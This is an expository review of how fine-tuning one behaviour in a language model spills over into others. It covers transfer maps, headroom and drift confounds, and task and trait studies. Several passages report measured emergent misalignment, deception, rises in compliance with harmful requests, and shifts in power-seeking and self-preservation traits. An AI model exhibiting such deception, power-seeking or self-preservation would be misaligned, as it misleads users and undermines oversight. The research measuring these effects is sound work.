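# Asymmetric spillover between fine-tuned behaviours in language models

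## What it means for one trained behaviour to spill over into another

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large corpus to predict text. Developers use it, for example, to make the model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, or answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. The training data usually targets one behaviour, but the same weights produce everything the model does, so changing them usually alters other behaviours too. Spillover is the change in a behaviour that the training did not target, measured against the same model before that training.

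Training a model towards one behaviour can change a second behaviour more than training towards the second changes the first. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models towards one trait at a time and scored the resulting models on 24 traits. Training towards honesty and humility lowered narcissism by roughly 0.59 standard deviations, while training towards narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only about 0.08.

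Causal inference distinguishes an intervention's intended effect from its spillover. A vaccine, for example, may also protect the unvaccinated neighbours of the people who receive it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs but not its weights. The paper scores a steering method by subtracting the spillover from the effect on the target value, so a method that raises every value equally scores zero.

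### Three common forms of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. The developer collects questions with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers to one question, a preferred answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, a benchmark for detecting training data, write the loss for one pair as

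−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't require example answers to imitate. The model produces several answers to a question, and a reward function scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely,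 but limits how far each update can go.

Developers often run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, with each stage starting from the model the previous one produced. Spillover depends on the training method as well as on the behaviour being trained. When Hunter and colleagues trained towards the same traits with SFT and with GRPO, the two sets of spillover effects correlated at only 0.42.

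Most experiments in this field train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added low-rank weights, and keep the model's original weights fixed. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 32 consists of two thin matrices that together hold about 1.6% as many numbers. Training one takes little enough compute to repeat dozens of times with different training targets. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine open-weight models on four benchmarks in eleven languages, and compared adapters with full fine-tuning for some of these combinations. The effects from the two methods correlated at 0.83 but had the same sign in only about two thirds of cases, so adapter results are a better guide to the broad pattern than to any single effect.

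### How a behaviour gets a score

Some behaviours can be scored with an answer key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the score is the share of correct choices. Sycophancy and power-seeking have no answer key, so researchers usually use a judge model, a second language model that rates each answer against a written rubric. Hunter and colleagues first had their judge decide whether each answer contained any evidence about the trait, discarded the answers that did not, and then had it rate the rest from 0 to 100. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, asked their judge for a yes or no and reported the share of answers that showed the behaviour. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, instead measured warmth by using the older model GPT-2 to compute how much more probable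 a text is after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said".

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on the judge and the cut-off. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Measuring spillover as the difference between the rates before and after training helps a little, because the effect of a judge's harshness cancels out if it is the same both times. This requires using the same judge and cut-off throughout.

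Refusals need their own scoring rule. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The benchmark counts refusals as safe answers when scoring dangerous content but excludes them when scoring hallucination, because a refusal contains no claim to check. A model that only refuses more often will therefore look safer on dangerous content, and its hallucination rate will be based on fewer answers, possibly to easier questions.

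### An invented map of three behaviours

The source is the behaviour or task that the developer trains, and the target is the one on which the effect is measured. A transfer map is a table with one row per source and one column per target. Each cell holds the signed effect of that source on that target. The on-target effect is the change in the trained behaviour itself. It would appear on the diagonal, and it indicates how strong the training was.

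The numbers below are invented. They are changes, in points on a 0–100 scale, in three behaviours: warmth, refusal of harmful requests, and calibration (stating uncertainty accurately).

| Source (trained) | Effect on warmth | Effect on refusal | Effect on calibration | Mean absolute outgoing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | – | −6 | −10 | 8 |
| Refusal | −2 | – | +1 | 1.5 |
| Calibration | −3 | +4 | – | 3.5 |
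| Mean absolute incoming effect | 2.5 | 5 | 5.5 | |

Each outgoing figure is the average size of the effects in a row, ignoring their signs, so warmth gets (6 + 10)/2 = 8. Each incoming figure is the same average for a column, so calibration gets (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. A donor is a behaviour whose training changes many others, for better or worse, and a recipient is a behaviour that changes when many others are trained. In this map, warmth is the donor, and calibration and refusal are recipients. However, "many" means two here because the map has only three behaviours, and nearly all of calibration's incoming score comes from warmth.

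None of this should be taken as a finding about real warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to answer more warmly, and the warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

The averages ignore signs because positive and negative effects would otherwise cancel. With signs, calibration's outgoing effects would average (−3 + 4)/2 = +0.5, which makes calibration training look nearly inert although it moves both of its targets by several points. Cancellation happens in real data too. Dymkiewicz and colleagues define their donor and recipient scores as signed means, and ARC-Challenge has a recipient score of 0.03 percentage points. Training on the three other benchmarks had effects of −0.43, +0.36 and +0.14 on ARC-Challenge, with an average size of 0.31.

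Absolute means have the opposite fault, because noise does not cancel in them. If every cell has a random error of two points, up or down, a source that has no effect on other behaviours gets a donor score of 2, which is higher than refusal's score in the invented map. Signed means are still the right way to measure whether training does good or harm on balance, but absolute means are better for finding donors, provided that repeated runs show how large the noise is.

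A developer with a trustworthy map of this kind would use it to decide which of several objectives to train first, and which other behaviours to retest after training on one of them.

### What can pass for asymmetry

Either question is worth asking only if the differences in the map come from the behaviours themselves. At least four other things could make the map asymmetric.

Unequal training strength is the most obvious confound, because stronger training moves everything more. Across 237 successful runs, Hunter and colleagues found that the average effect on other traits was about a quarter of the on-target effect, and that the two tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.45. In the invented example, if warmth training raised warmth by 40 points while refusal training raised refusal by only 4, because refusal started at 95, then the other behaviours moved by 8/40 = 0.2 points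 per point of on-target gain under warmth training and 1.5/4 = 0.375 under refusal training, which reverses the donor ranking. This adjustment is crude because it assumes the two effects are proportional, and a correlation of 0.45 is far from that. Stopping each training run at a similar on-target gain is better, where the scale allows it.

In the study by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, has the highest donor score of the four benchmarks. Its training signal covered both the question and the answer, while the signal for the other three covered only the answer. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may explain part of TruthfulQA's strength as a donor.

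Headroom, the distance a score can still move before it reaches the end of its scale, differs between targets as well. Refusal at 95 can rise by 5 points at most, and calibration at 60 can rise by 40. Domingues and colleagues correct for this by dividing the change by the room that was left:

(r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

In the invented map, calibration training raises refusal from 0.95 to 0.99. The largest possible increase was 0.05, so the corrected effect is 0.04/0.05 = 0.80. Education researchers have long used the same ratio for test scores and call it normalized gain. Hake defines it in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* as the actual gain divided by the maximum possible gain.

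The correction needs care near the top of a scale. If only 0.05 of room remains, an error of 0.01 by the judge shifts the result by 0.20. Domingues and colleagues give a similar warning about deception, which their models already showed at rates of 0.46 to 0.70 before fine-tuning.

The formula also handles falling scores badly, because it divides by the distance from the starting score to the maximum, while a falling score moves toward the minimum. Warmth training lowers refusal from 0.95 to 0.89, and the formula gives −0.06/0.05 = −1.2, which is hard to interpret as a share of anything. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a variant that divides a fall by the starting score, which gives −0.06/0.95, or about −0.06. This value is easier to interpret, but it makes the fall look trivial. If the score is the share of harmful requests that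 the model refuses, compliance has risen from 5% to 11%. The corrected numbers are useful for comparing directions of spillover, but the raw ones should be reported alongside them.

Fine-tuning also causes drift, which is change that occurs whatever behaviour the training targets. Suppose any fine-tuning, even on neutral text, lowers calibration by 7 points and leaves warmth and refusal unchanged. Then only 3 of the 10 points that calibration lost to warmth training are due to warmth. Calibration training also lowers warmth by 3, so the most striking asymmetry in the map disappears. Relative to neutral training, refusal training raises calibration by 8, and refusal overtakes warmth as a donor, by 5 to 4.5.

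Drift on this scale is plausible. Hunter and colleagues trained models on data designed to bring out no particular trait, and one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.34 lower on caring about the user. Averaged over the runs that targeted other traits, the drop was 0.99. The amount of spillover left depends on which of these figures one subtracts, and they differ by a factor of about three. Gupta and colleagues found a similar baseline when they fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless statements of unpopular aesthetic taste. Their judge still marked 5.88% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned.

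For a single trained behaviour, a well-chosen control can show whether a side effect comes from that behaviour or from fine-tuning itself. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of their models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style instead of a warm one. Warm training had raised error rates by about 7 percentage points on average. The cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the original models to 13 points better, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the increase.

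A final possible explanation for apparent spillover is that the training data already contain the target behaviour. If warm answers are written without hedges, they teach poor calibration directly, and the result would look like spillover from warmth. Hunter and colleagues scored every reference answer on all the other traits and rewrote or replaced the worst ones, but they concede that their data never cleanly isolate one trait. Domingues and colleagues instead remove test items that overlap with the training domain, such as requests for malware when the model was trained on insecure code.

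Fine-tuning data can also suppress the behaviour being tested for spillover. Hahm and colleagues trained models on documents about invented characters with two habits each, then fine-tuned on one habit and looked for the other. One character, Ducky, explains science in the voice of a rubber duck and talks people out of their human friendships. Fine-tuning on the duck voice brought out the hostility to friendships. Fine-tuning on the hostility never brought out the voice, although fine-tuning in this direction brought out the other habit almost every time for the two other characters. The link between Ducky's habits may run only one way, or the voice may have been suppressed by training on the thousand answers that taught the hostility, which came from instructions that never asked for a duck's voice. The researchers suggest the second explanation but note that their experiment does not isolate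 it.

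## Transfer measured between tasks and datasets

Researchers measured transfer between tasks well before they measured it between traits such as honesty or warmth. A task with an answer key is easy to score, so one study can make thousands of measurements, and the largest transfer maps cover tasks rather than traits.

### Early maps of vision and language tasks

Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018), in *Taskonomy*, mapped transfer between 26 computer vision tasks, such as estimating the distance to each point in an image (depth) and the direction each surface faces (surface normals). They labelled the same four million indoor images for every task, so that differences between images couldn't explain differences in transfer. They trained one network on each task. To measure transfer from a source task to a target task, they froze the part of the source network that turns an image into an internal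 representation, then trained a small second network to perform the target task from that representation alone. If the small network does well after little training, the source network's representation already contains the information required for the target task.

Errors on different tasks come in different units, so for each target, Zamir and colleagues counted how often one source beat another across images. They turned these win rates into one score per source. The scores for each target add up to 1, so they rank the sources for that target but can't show which targets gain most overall.

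Given a limit on how many tasks to train from scratch, an optimiser used the map to choose those tasks and the sources for the rest. For a set of ten tasks, this cut the labelled data needed by about two thirds with nearly the same performance. Building the map took about 3,000 transfers and 47,886 GPU-hours. Transfer from surface normals to depth worked better than transfer from depth to normals, which was surprising because normals are easy to compute from depth by taking derivatives.

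By 2020 researchers were also measuring transfer between language tasks, and two more studies followed in 2023. In *TaskWeb*, Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) ran about 25,000 transfers among 22 tasks. They fine-tuned a model on the source task and then on 1,000 examples of the target task, and compared it with a model fine-tuned only on those 1,000 examples. Of the 210 pairs they tested in both directions, 97 had an effect with the same sign both ways, slightly fewer than the 105 expected if each sign were a coin toss. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since an effect close to zero can come out with either sign.

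Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, kept the total amount of training fixed and tested whether mixing in data for one skill lowers the loss on another. A model that did a quarter of its training on writing questions in Spanish, and the rest on related skills in Spanish and English, ended with a 4.1% lower loss on that skill than a model trained on nothing else. Their algorithm uses a graph of these effects to shift training towards skills that help others. Testing every pair takes a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of skills, so they also offer a faster method that trains briefly on each skill once. Their published graphs set negative effects to zero, so they can be used to find helpful data but don't show where training on one skill harms another.

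Zamir et al. and Kim et al. both trained on the source and then on the target, so they measured how well a source prepares a model to learn the target. Spillover is the effect on the target of training on the source alone.

### One benchmark, one language, one run

Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured spillover by fine-tuning nine models on one benchmark in one language at a time, with 44 such combinations for each model. They used about 200 to 300 examples and three random seeds for each combination, and tested each fine-tuned model on all the other combinations. The average score rose by 0.89 percentage points, and 59.7% of the effects were positive. They counted a fall of one point or more as harm.

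| What differs between source and target | Mean change (points) | Share that improved | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | +1.25 | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| Task only | +0.81 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| Both | +0.78 | 57.7% | 9.5% |

Each test has 400 questions, so a one-point fall means four fewer correct answers. If training changed the outcome on 20 questions at random, the score would typically move by about 1.1 points in a single run. Averaging over three seeds reduces this variation, but some of the harm in the table is probably still noise.

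The rates also depend on the adapter's rank, which sets how many weights the adapter adds. Dymkiewicz and colleagues varied the rank on a subset of models and sources. The harm rate rose from 3.8% at rank 8 to 18.8% at rank 128, while the mean gain levelled off at about 0.9 points from rank 64. The main experiment used rank 32.

The next table shows the effects between tasks within the same language. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and Global-MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

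| Source | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | Global-MMLU | Donor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | – | −0.01 | +0.24 | +3.09 | 1.11 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.43 | – | +1.24 | +2.71 | 1.17 |
| HellaSwag | +0.36 | −0.15 | – | +2.55 | 0.92 |
| Global-MMLU | +0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | – | 0.03 |
| Recipient score | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.52 | 2.78 | |

Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as the strongest donor and the most fragile recipient. They suggest that the response patterns it tests, which suppress plausible falsehoods, are easy to overwrite. But its average losses are at most 0.15 points, so "fragile" is a strong word, and it would be safer to call TruthfulQA the one task that gains nothing from the others.

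Global-MMLU shows the opposite pattern. It gains between 2.5 and 3.1 points from training on any of the other tasks, but training on it barely improves them. The researchers attribute its gains to knowledge and reasoning patterns learned from the other tasks. But training on Global-MMLU in a different language raised its score by only 0.69 points on average, and 21.5% of those effects were harmful, which makes this explanation doubtful. If the gains came from the knowledge that Global-MMLU tests, its own questions in translation should help at least as much as HellaSwag does. The cause may be something less tied to content, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

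The Global-MMLU column also distorts the donor scores, because one very receptive target in a small map can make every other task look like a donor. The other three tasks' scores include a large gain on Global-MMLU, but Global-MMLU's own score cannot, because no task is its own target. Without that column, the donor scores are 0.41 for TruthfulQA, about 0.1 each for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and 0.03 for Global-MMLU. TruthfulQA's lead grows, although it also had the fuller training signal, and Global-MMLU looks much like ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

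A statistical breakdown of the effects by Dymkiewicz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They split the variance into shares due to the model, the source and the target. When only the language differed, the target accounted for 75% of the variance and the source for 9%. When only the task differed, the shares were 49% and 2%. Which ability was tested therefore predicts the size of an effect much better than what the model was trained on.

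The detailed rankings were much less stable. For each source, the researchers ranked the targets by how much they gained in each model, then compared the rankings across models on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The median agreement was between 0.03 and 0.13. Averages over nine models can support a statement such as "Spanish gains more than Bengali", but a developer can't use them to predict which target will gain most in one particular model.

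### Answer length and class balance

A score can change for reasons that have little to do with the ability it is meant to measure. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on each of nine datasets covering mathematics, code, logical inference, sentiment and toxicity. Training on code raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 9.40 points, while training on mathematics lowered accuracy on code by 1.05 points.

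Mathematics training had an on-target effect of 35 points, against 8 for code training, so weak mathematics training can't explain this difference. But the fall of 1.05 is within sampling error for a test of roughly 2,000 questions, so the evidence indicates that code training helps mathematics, while mathematics training does little for code.

In a second, apparently larger asymmetry, training on product reviews from the online shop Flipkart raised the GSM8K score by 4.81 points, while mathematics training lowered Flipkart accuracy by 17.45 points. The Flipkart task is to label each review as positive, neutral or negative. Depending on the training data, accuracy on it moved from 64% to anywhere between 6% and 86%. A change in the model's default label could produce swings of that size without any change in how well it reads reviews. About 81% of the reviews are positive and 5% neutral,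 so a model that always answers "positive" would score about 81%, and one that always answers "neutral" about 5%.

To test the role of label proportions, Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from around 20% to 50% and trained again. Balancing the data lowered accuracy on film reviews from 77% to 58% and raised accuracy on toxicity detection from 39% to 50%. The training task was the same in both versions, so sentiment training has no single effect on these targets.

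They give answer length as another hidden cause. Training on Goat, a dataset of bare arithmetic with short answers, raised GSM8K scores by only 3.64 points. This was less than half the gain from training on code, where answers are closer in length to worked mathematical solutions. This comparison is weaker because code differs from arithmetic in more than answer length, and might also teach the model to work in steps.

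### Fixed-budget mixtures from one corpus

Comparisons between separate datasets always have this problem, because the datasets differ in subject, style and length as well as in task. *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) reduces it by generating all its tasks from the same 110 neuroscience papers on motor control. GPT-5-mini wrote eight types of questions and answers from these papers. Four types have closed answers: filling in a blank, multiple choice with one correct option, multiple choice with several, and matching terms. The other four require written answers: definitions, causal explanations, multi-hop questions (which combine two pieces of evidence) and critiques of a study's method.

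Siboni and Rostami also train on mixtures of source tasks. Each run uses 6,000 examples, split equally among one to seven task types, and never includes the target. Adding a source therefore leaves fewer examples of the others. The study comprises 751 runs on five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and on a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

Seven possible sources allow 127 mixtures for each target. Instead of training on them all, Siboni and Rostami train on some and fit a linear regression:

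y_T(M) = μ_T + Σ β_{S→T} · z_S + ε

Here y_T(M) is the accuracy on target T after training on mixture M. The indicator z_S is 1 if the mixture contains source S and 0 otherwise, μ_T is a constant for the target, and ε is the error. The coefficient β_{S→T} is the effect of adding source S at a fixed budget. *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (Li, Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) used a similar method and showed that the number of mixtures needed for the fit grows only in proportion to the number of sources.

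A regression of this kind can't separate the effects of the sources from a general benefit of having more of them. If every coefficient rises by one point and each source carries a one-point penalty, every prediction stays the same. For example, a mixture of three sources gains three points and loses three. The regression can determine only the differences between sources, so Siboni and Rostami subtract the average coefficient for each target. When definitions are the target, multi-hop questions have a coefficient of −1.92 and the average source has −0.68. The centred coefficient of −1.24 is the change in accuracy when multi-hop questions replace an average source.

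Centring makes the entries comparable across targets, but it also makes the effects on each target add up to zero, so a signed recipient score would be zero for every task, much as in *Taskonomy*. The absolute sizes of the entries still differ by target. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, they average 3.8 points for causal explanations, 2.8 for multi-hop questions, 1.6 for critiques, 1.0 for definitions, and less than 0.4 for each closed task. The averages by source range only from about 0.5 to 2.5, so the target matters more than the source, as in the work of Dymkiewicz and colleagues. Headroom explains some of this, because term matching is close to its ceiling and the untrained models already score about 79% on single-answer multiple choice.

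The five most asymmetric pairs on Qwen3-32B all involve two tasks with written answers:

| A | B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | Causal explanations | +10.71 | +2.55 |
| Definitions | Multi-hop questions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Critiques | Multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 |
| Causal explanations | Critiques | +3.11 | −2.37 |
| Definitions | Causal explanations | +2.49 | −2.25 |

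To separate asymmetry from noise, Siboni and Rostami resampled the mixtures many times and recomputed the difference between the two directions. The 95% interval for this difference excluded zero in 14 of the 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B and in 13 on the Mistral model. One direction clearly helped and the other clearly hurt in only 3 pairs on Qwen3-32B and 4 on Mistral.

In these few cases, "hurts" means "does worse than an average source". Adding multi-hop questions to a mixture also hurts definitions in absolute terms, lowering accuracy by 1.92 points. Causal explanations help critiques, but adding critiques leaves accuracy on causal explanations almost unchanged, since the average source raises it by 2.40 points and critiques have a centred effect of −2.37.

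### Why a similarity score cannot hold this information

A common shortcut is to choose sources by their similarity to the target instead of doing training runs, for example by comparing numerical representations of their texts. Such a similarity score is the same in both directions. For definitions and multi-hop questions, the single number closest to both effects is their average, about +2.0, which is off by 3.3 points in each direction and has the wrong sign in one. Across the whole Qwen3-32B map, differences between directions, which no symmetric score can reproduce, account for about 35% of the sum of the squared entries. Some of that share is noise in the estimates.

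Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that languages with similar syntax tend to help each other more, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between syntactic distance and transfer. But Portuguese training raised Spanish scores by 2.99 points, while Spanish training raised Portuguese scores by only 1.50. Syntactic distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference.

Another weakness of similarity is that it doesn't measure whether training on one dataset helps with another task. Krishna and colleagues found that their logical inference data closely resembled their mathematics data, yet training on it didn't help with mathematics, while training on the very dissimilar Flipkart reviews did. Siboni and Rostami used a similarity score to choose the sources for multi-hop questions. When they allowed five sources, the selection included critiques, the most harmful source for that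 target, and accuracy was 13 to 16 points lower than with the mixture chosen from the transfer map.

### Predictions recorded in advance

Siboni and Rostami used their map to predict the results of new training runs. For each of the three reasoning targets (causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques), they chose a mixture that kept every source with a positive uncentred coefficient. Before training, they recorded the predicted improvement of each mixture over an equal mixture of all seven sources. They did this for both models and for a second corpus, which gave eight cases in which the chosen mixture differed from the equal one.

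The predictions were off by 2.31 points on average. Predicting no difference would have been off by 6.20, and the best constant, picked with hindsight, by 4.80. Six of the eight mixtures improved on the equal mixture. The other two, both for causal explanations, did worse by amounts within the noise.

On Qwen3-32B, the equal mixture raised multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%, while the chosen mixture raised it to 34%. Critique accuracy rose from 8% to 16%. Most of the predicted gain on these two targets came from dropping a single source. Scores on the other tasks fell by an average of 2.40 points, so a mixture that suits one target is not good in general.

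Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the gains. Mixtures with fewer sources contain more examples from each, so changing which sources are included also changes the amount of data from each. Written answers are also scored automatically by how closely their text matches a reference answer from GPT-5-mini. When Siboni and Rostami counted only single-sentence answers, the two largest gains remained, but two of the other effects disappeared or reversed.

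Estimating the map takes little compute. The full set of 94 mixtures takes roughly 85 GPU-hours on Qwen3-32B. Choosing a mixture from a map estimated with only 24 randomly drawn runs, which take about 22 GPU-hours, gave a benefit of 4.83 points, 96% of the 5.03 points obtained with the full set.

The map is also similar across models. Maps from four smaller versions of Qwen3, down to 0.6 billion parameters, correlated with the 32B map at 0.76 to 0.92, and the Mistral map correlated with it at 0.88. Mixtures chosen on the 32B model beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 cases on the smaller ones. These models agreed far more closely than those Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared, probably partly because the effects were larger and easier to measure, with 6,000 training examples per run instead of about 270, and about 2,000 test questions for most tasks instead of 400.

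Agreement was weaker on the second corpus, a collection of abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. Its map correlated with the neuroscience maps at only 0.55 for Qwen3-32B and 0.28 for Mistral, and choosing a mixture from it worked no better than using the widest one. Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data, not the model. The stability across models supports this, but the low agreement between corpora is weaker evidence, because the second corpus also had a tenth as many test questions and much smaller pools of training examples. A poorly measured map would disagree with the others even if the true effects were the same.

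### From accuracies to behaviours

These scores are all accuracies, which limits what they can show about behaviours such as sycophancy or refusal. Higher accuracy is an improvement because it means more correct answers, whereas more refusal can be good or bad depending on the request. Task training also often teaches a model to do something it did badly before, while training a trait mostly changes how likely the model is to give each of several answers it could already produce. The task maps do not show that these two kinds of change spread in the same way.

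Of the datasets Dymkiewicz and colleagues use, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring a behaviour, but they score it as multiple choice. A model can pick the true statement from a list and still tell users what they want to hear. The finding that TruthfulQA is the strongest donor is therefore no evidence that honesty training would have wide effects. Testing for those effects requires experiments that train one trait at a time and score the others.

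The two main studies also measure different quantities, so the signs in their maps can't be compared directly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues compare a model trained on one source with the same model before training. Siboni and Rostami compare mixtures with each other, so a source with a negative entry may still leave the model better than it was before training.

Evidence from vision suggests that the pattern of transfer between tasks can depend on the type of training. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on two tasks at once and compared the benefits with the transfer scores from *Taskonomy* for the same ten pairs. The correlation was −0.12, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few pairs. Training on surface normals improved every task they were paired with, but performance on surface normals usually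 got worse. The results also depended on network size, and the effects in small and large networks had a correlation of only 0.08.

The results from language models are more encouraging. Siboni and Rostami also ranked sources by how well a model did when trained on each one alone, then took as many of the top sources as they had chosen with the full map. On the neuroscience corpus, the resulting mixtures scored within 2.73 points of those chosen with the map in all six cases. Single-source runs may therefore be enough to find helpful data, at least when the tasks come from one corpus. With five sources instead of three, however, the mixture chosen by ranking included two sources that the map had excluded, and it scored 8.42 points lower than the map's mixture on one target.

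Developers usually train a model on one objective after another, and neither design matches this. A regression on mixtures ignores the order of its sources. When Siboni and Rostami trained models on pairs of sources in sequence, their map did not in general predict the effect of the order.

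## Experiments that train each behaviour in turn and measure the rest

Hunter and colleagues built their transfer map from 24 traits, each of which served as both source and target. Some come from personality psychology, such as narcissism, agreeableness and neuroticism. Others are AI safety concerns, such as power-seeking, sycophancy and self-preservation. A few describe how the model reasons, such as how confidently it states its views.

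The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which has had no training as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B from Nvidia. They induced traits in four ways. A system prompt instructs the model to show the trait. In-context learning puts eight example answers before the question. SFT trains the model on 50 example answers, and GRPO trains it using a judge model's score for the trait as the reward. Not every model got every method. There were 240 runs, one for each combination of trait, method and model tested.

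### Scores, overlapping questions and failed runs

Hunter and colleagues convert each of the judge's ratings s, which run from 0 to 100, and then average over the test questions for trait B:

score_B = (1/σ_B) · average of logit( (s + 0.5)/101 ), where logit(q) = log( q/(1 − q) )

Spillover is the change in this score. Dividing by σ_B puts the traits on a common scale, where σ_B is the standard deviation of the converted ratings across all versions of the model. The logit stretches both ends of the rating scale, so a rise from 89 to 99 adds 2.14 before the division, while a rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40.

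Stretching the ends of the scale is one way to handle limited headroom, because a model that already scores high can still show a sizeable gain. It also magnifies the judge's errors near the ends. The gap between ratings of 97 and 99 counts for more than twice as much as the gap between 50 and 60.

Test questions can themselves create spillover if they invite answers that bear on two traits at once. Hunter and colleagues screened their reference answers for this overlap, but removed a question only if its answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait. A question whose answers differ too much on exactly one unintended trait therefore passes the filter, and this overlap would appear in the map as a strong link between two traits.

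Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the model moved less than 0.2 in the intended direction on the trait being trained. Most of the SFT failures involved the same few traits. SFT towards neuroticism failed on all three models, so the SFT map shows only how training other traits affects neuroticism. SFT towards agreeableness, caring about the user and caring about animals failed on both instruction-tuned models, probably because these models already scored high on those traits. The SFT results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of training some of the traits developers are most likely to want.

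The ratio of side effects to the on-target effect, with a median of 0.27, varied little between methods and models, from 0.20 to 0.31.

### What predicts the effects

Training on 24 traits is a lot of work if a cheaper method can forecast the result. Hunter and colleagues compared several forecasts of SFT spillover with the measured effects, over all pairs of different traits in the three models:

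| Forecast of the effect of A on B | Rank correlation with the measured effect |
|---|---|
| The effect of the same training in the other two models | 0.71 |
| Drift: the average effect on B of training on every other trait | 0.58 |
| The effect of a system prompt for A on the same model | 0.58 |
| The effect of GRPO towards A on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best attempts | about 0.35 |
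| The effect of neutral fine-tuning on B | 0.34 |
| The correlation between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The effect of B on A | 0.18 |

Other models give the best forecast, but every model learned from the same 50 answers per trait. If the answers that teach cooperation also happen to be curt, for example, all three models will learn to be curt, and their maps will agree because of the data. The correlation of 0.71 therefore shows that a map made with one dataset applies to another model trained on the same data, but not that it would hold with a new set of answers for the same traits.

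The drift forecast assumes that every trained behaviour has the same effect on a given measured behaviour, yet it predicts as well as a system prompt for the right trait does. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found something similar for tasks: the target task explained far more of the variation than the source task did.

Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to forecast the spillover from the trait definitions, the test questions and the judge's instructions, without seeing any results. They gave it ten different briefs. In one it had to assume that training teaches surface style, in another that spillover follows human personality, and in two it could choose its own theory. Those two were among the three briefs that produced the best forecasts. The three trained models predicted the direction of their own changes correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude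 under one of its best briefs.

In-context examples predicted SFT spillover well in the base model (0.67) but poorly in its instruction-tuned version (0.16), where six of the 24 in-context runs had also failed.

The ranking changes for reinforcement learning. GRPO results on the other models again best predict GRPO spillover (0.63), but the effect in the opposite direction now comes second (0.56), ahead of system prompts (0.52). A developer who plans to use GRPO would learn more from a small GRPO experiment on another model than from a full SFT map of their own model.

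### How much comes from fine-tuning itself

Hunter and colleagues ran their neutral training on three copies of each model. In Qwen3.5-9B, the gap between the two estimates of drift is even wider for two other traits than for caring about the user:

| Trait | Change after neutral training | Average change after training on other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
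| Caring about the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

One likely reason for the gap is that several of the 24 traits, such as narcissism, power-seeking and claiming to be superintelligent, tend to rise together with claims of sentience, so the average drift includes their real effects on those claims. Neutral training better isolates the effect of fine-tuning itself, although there were only three runs per model.

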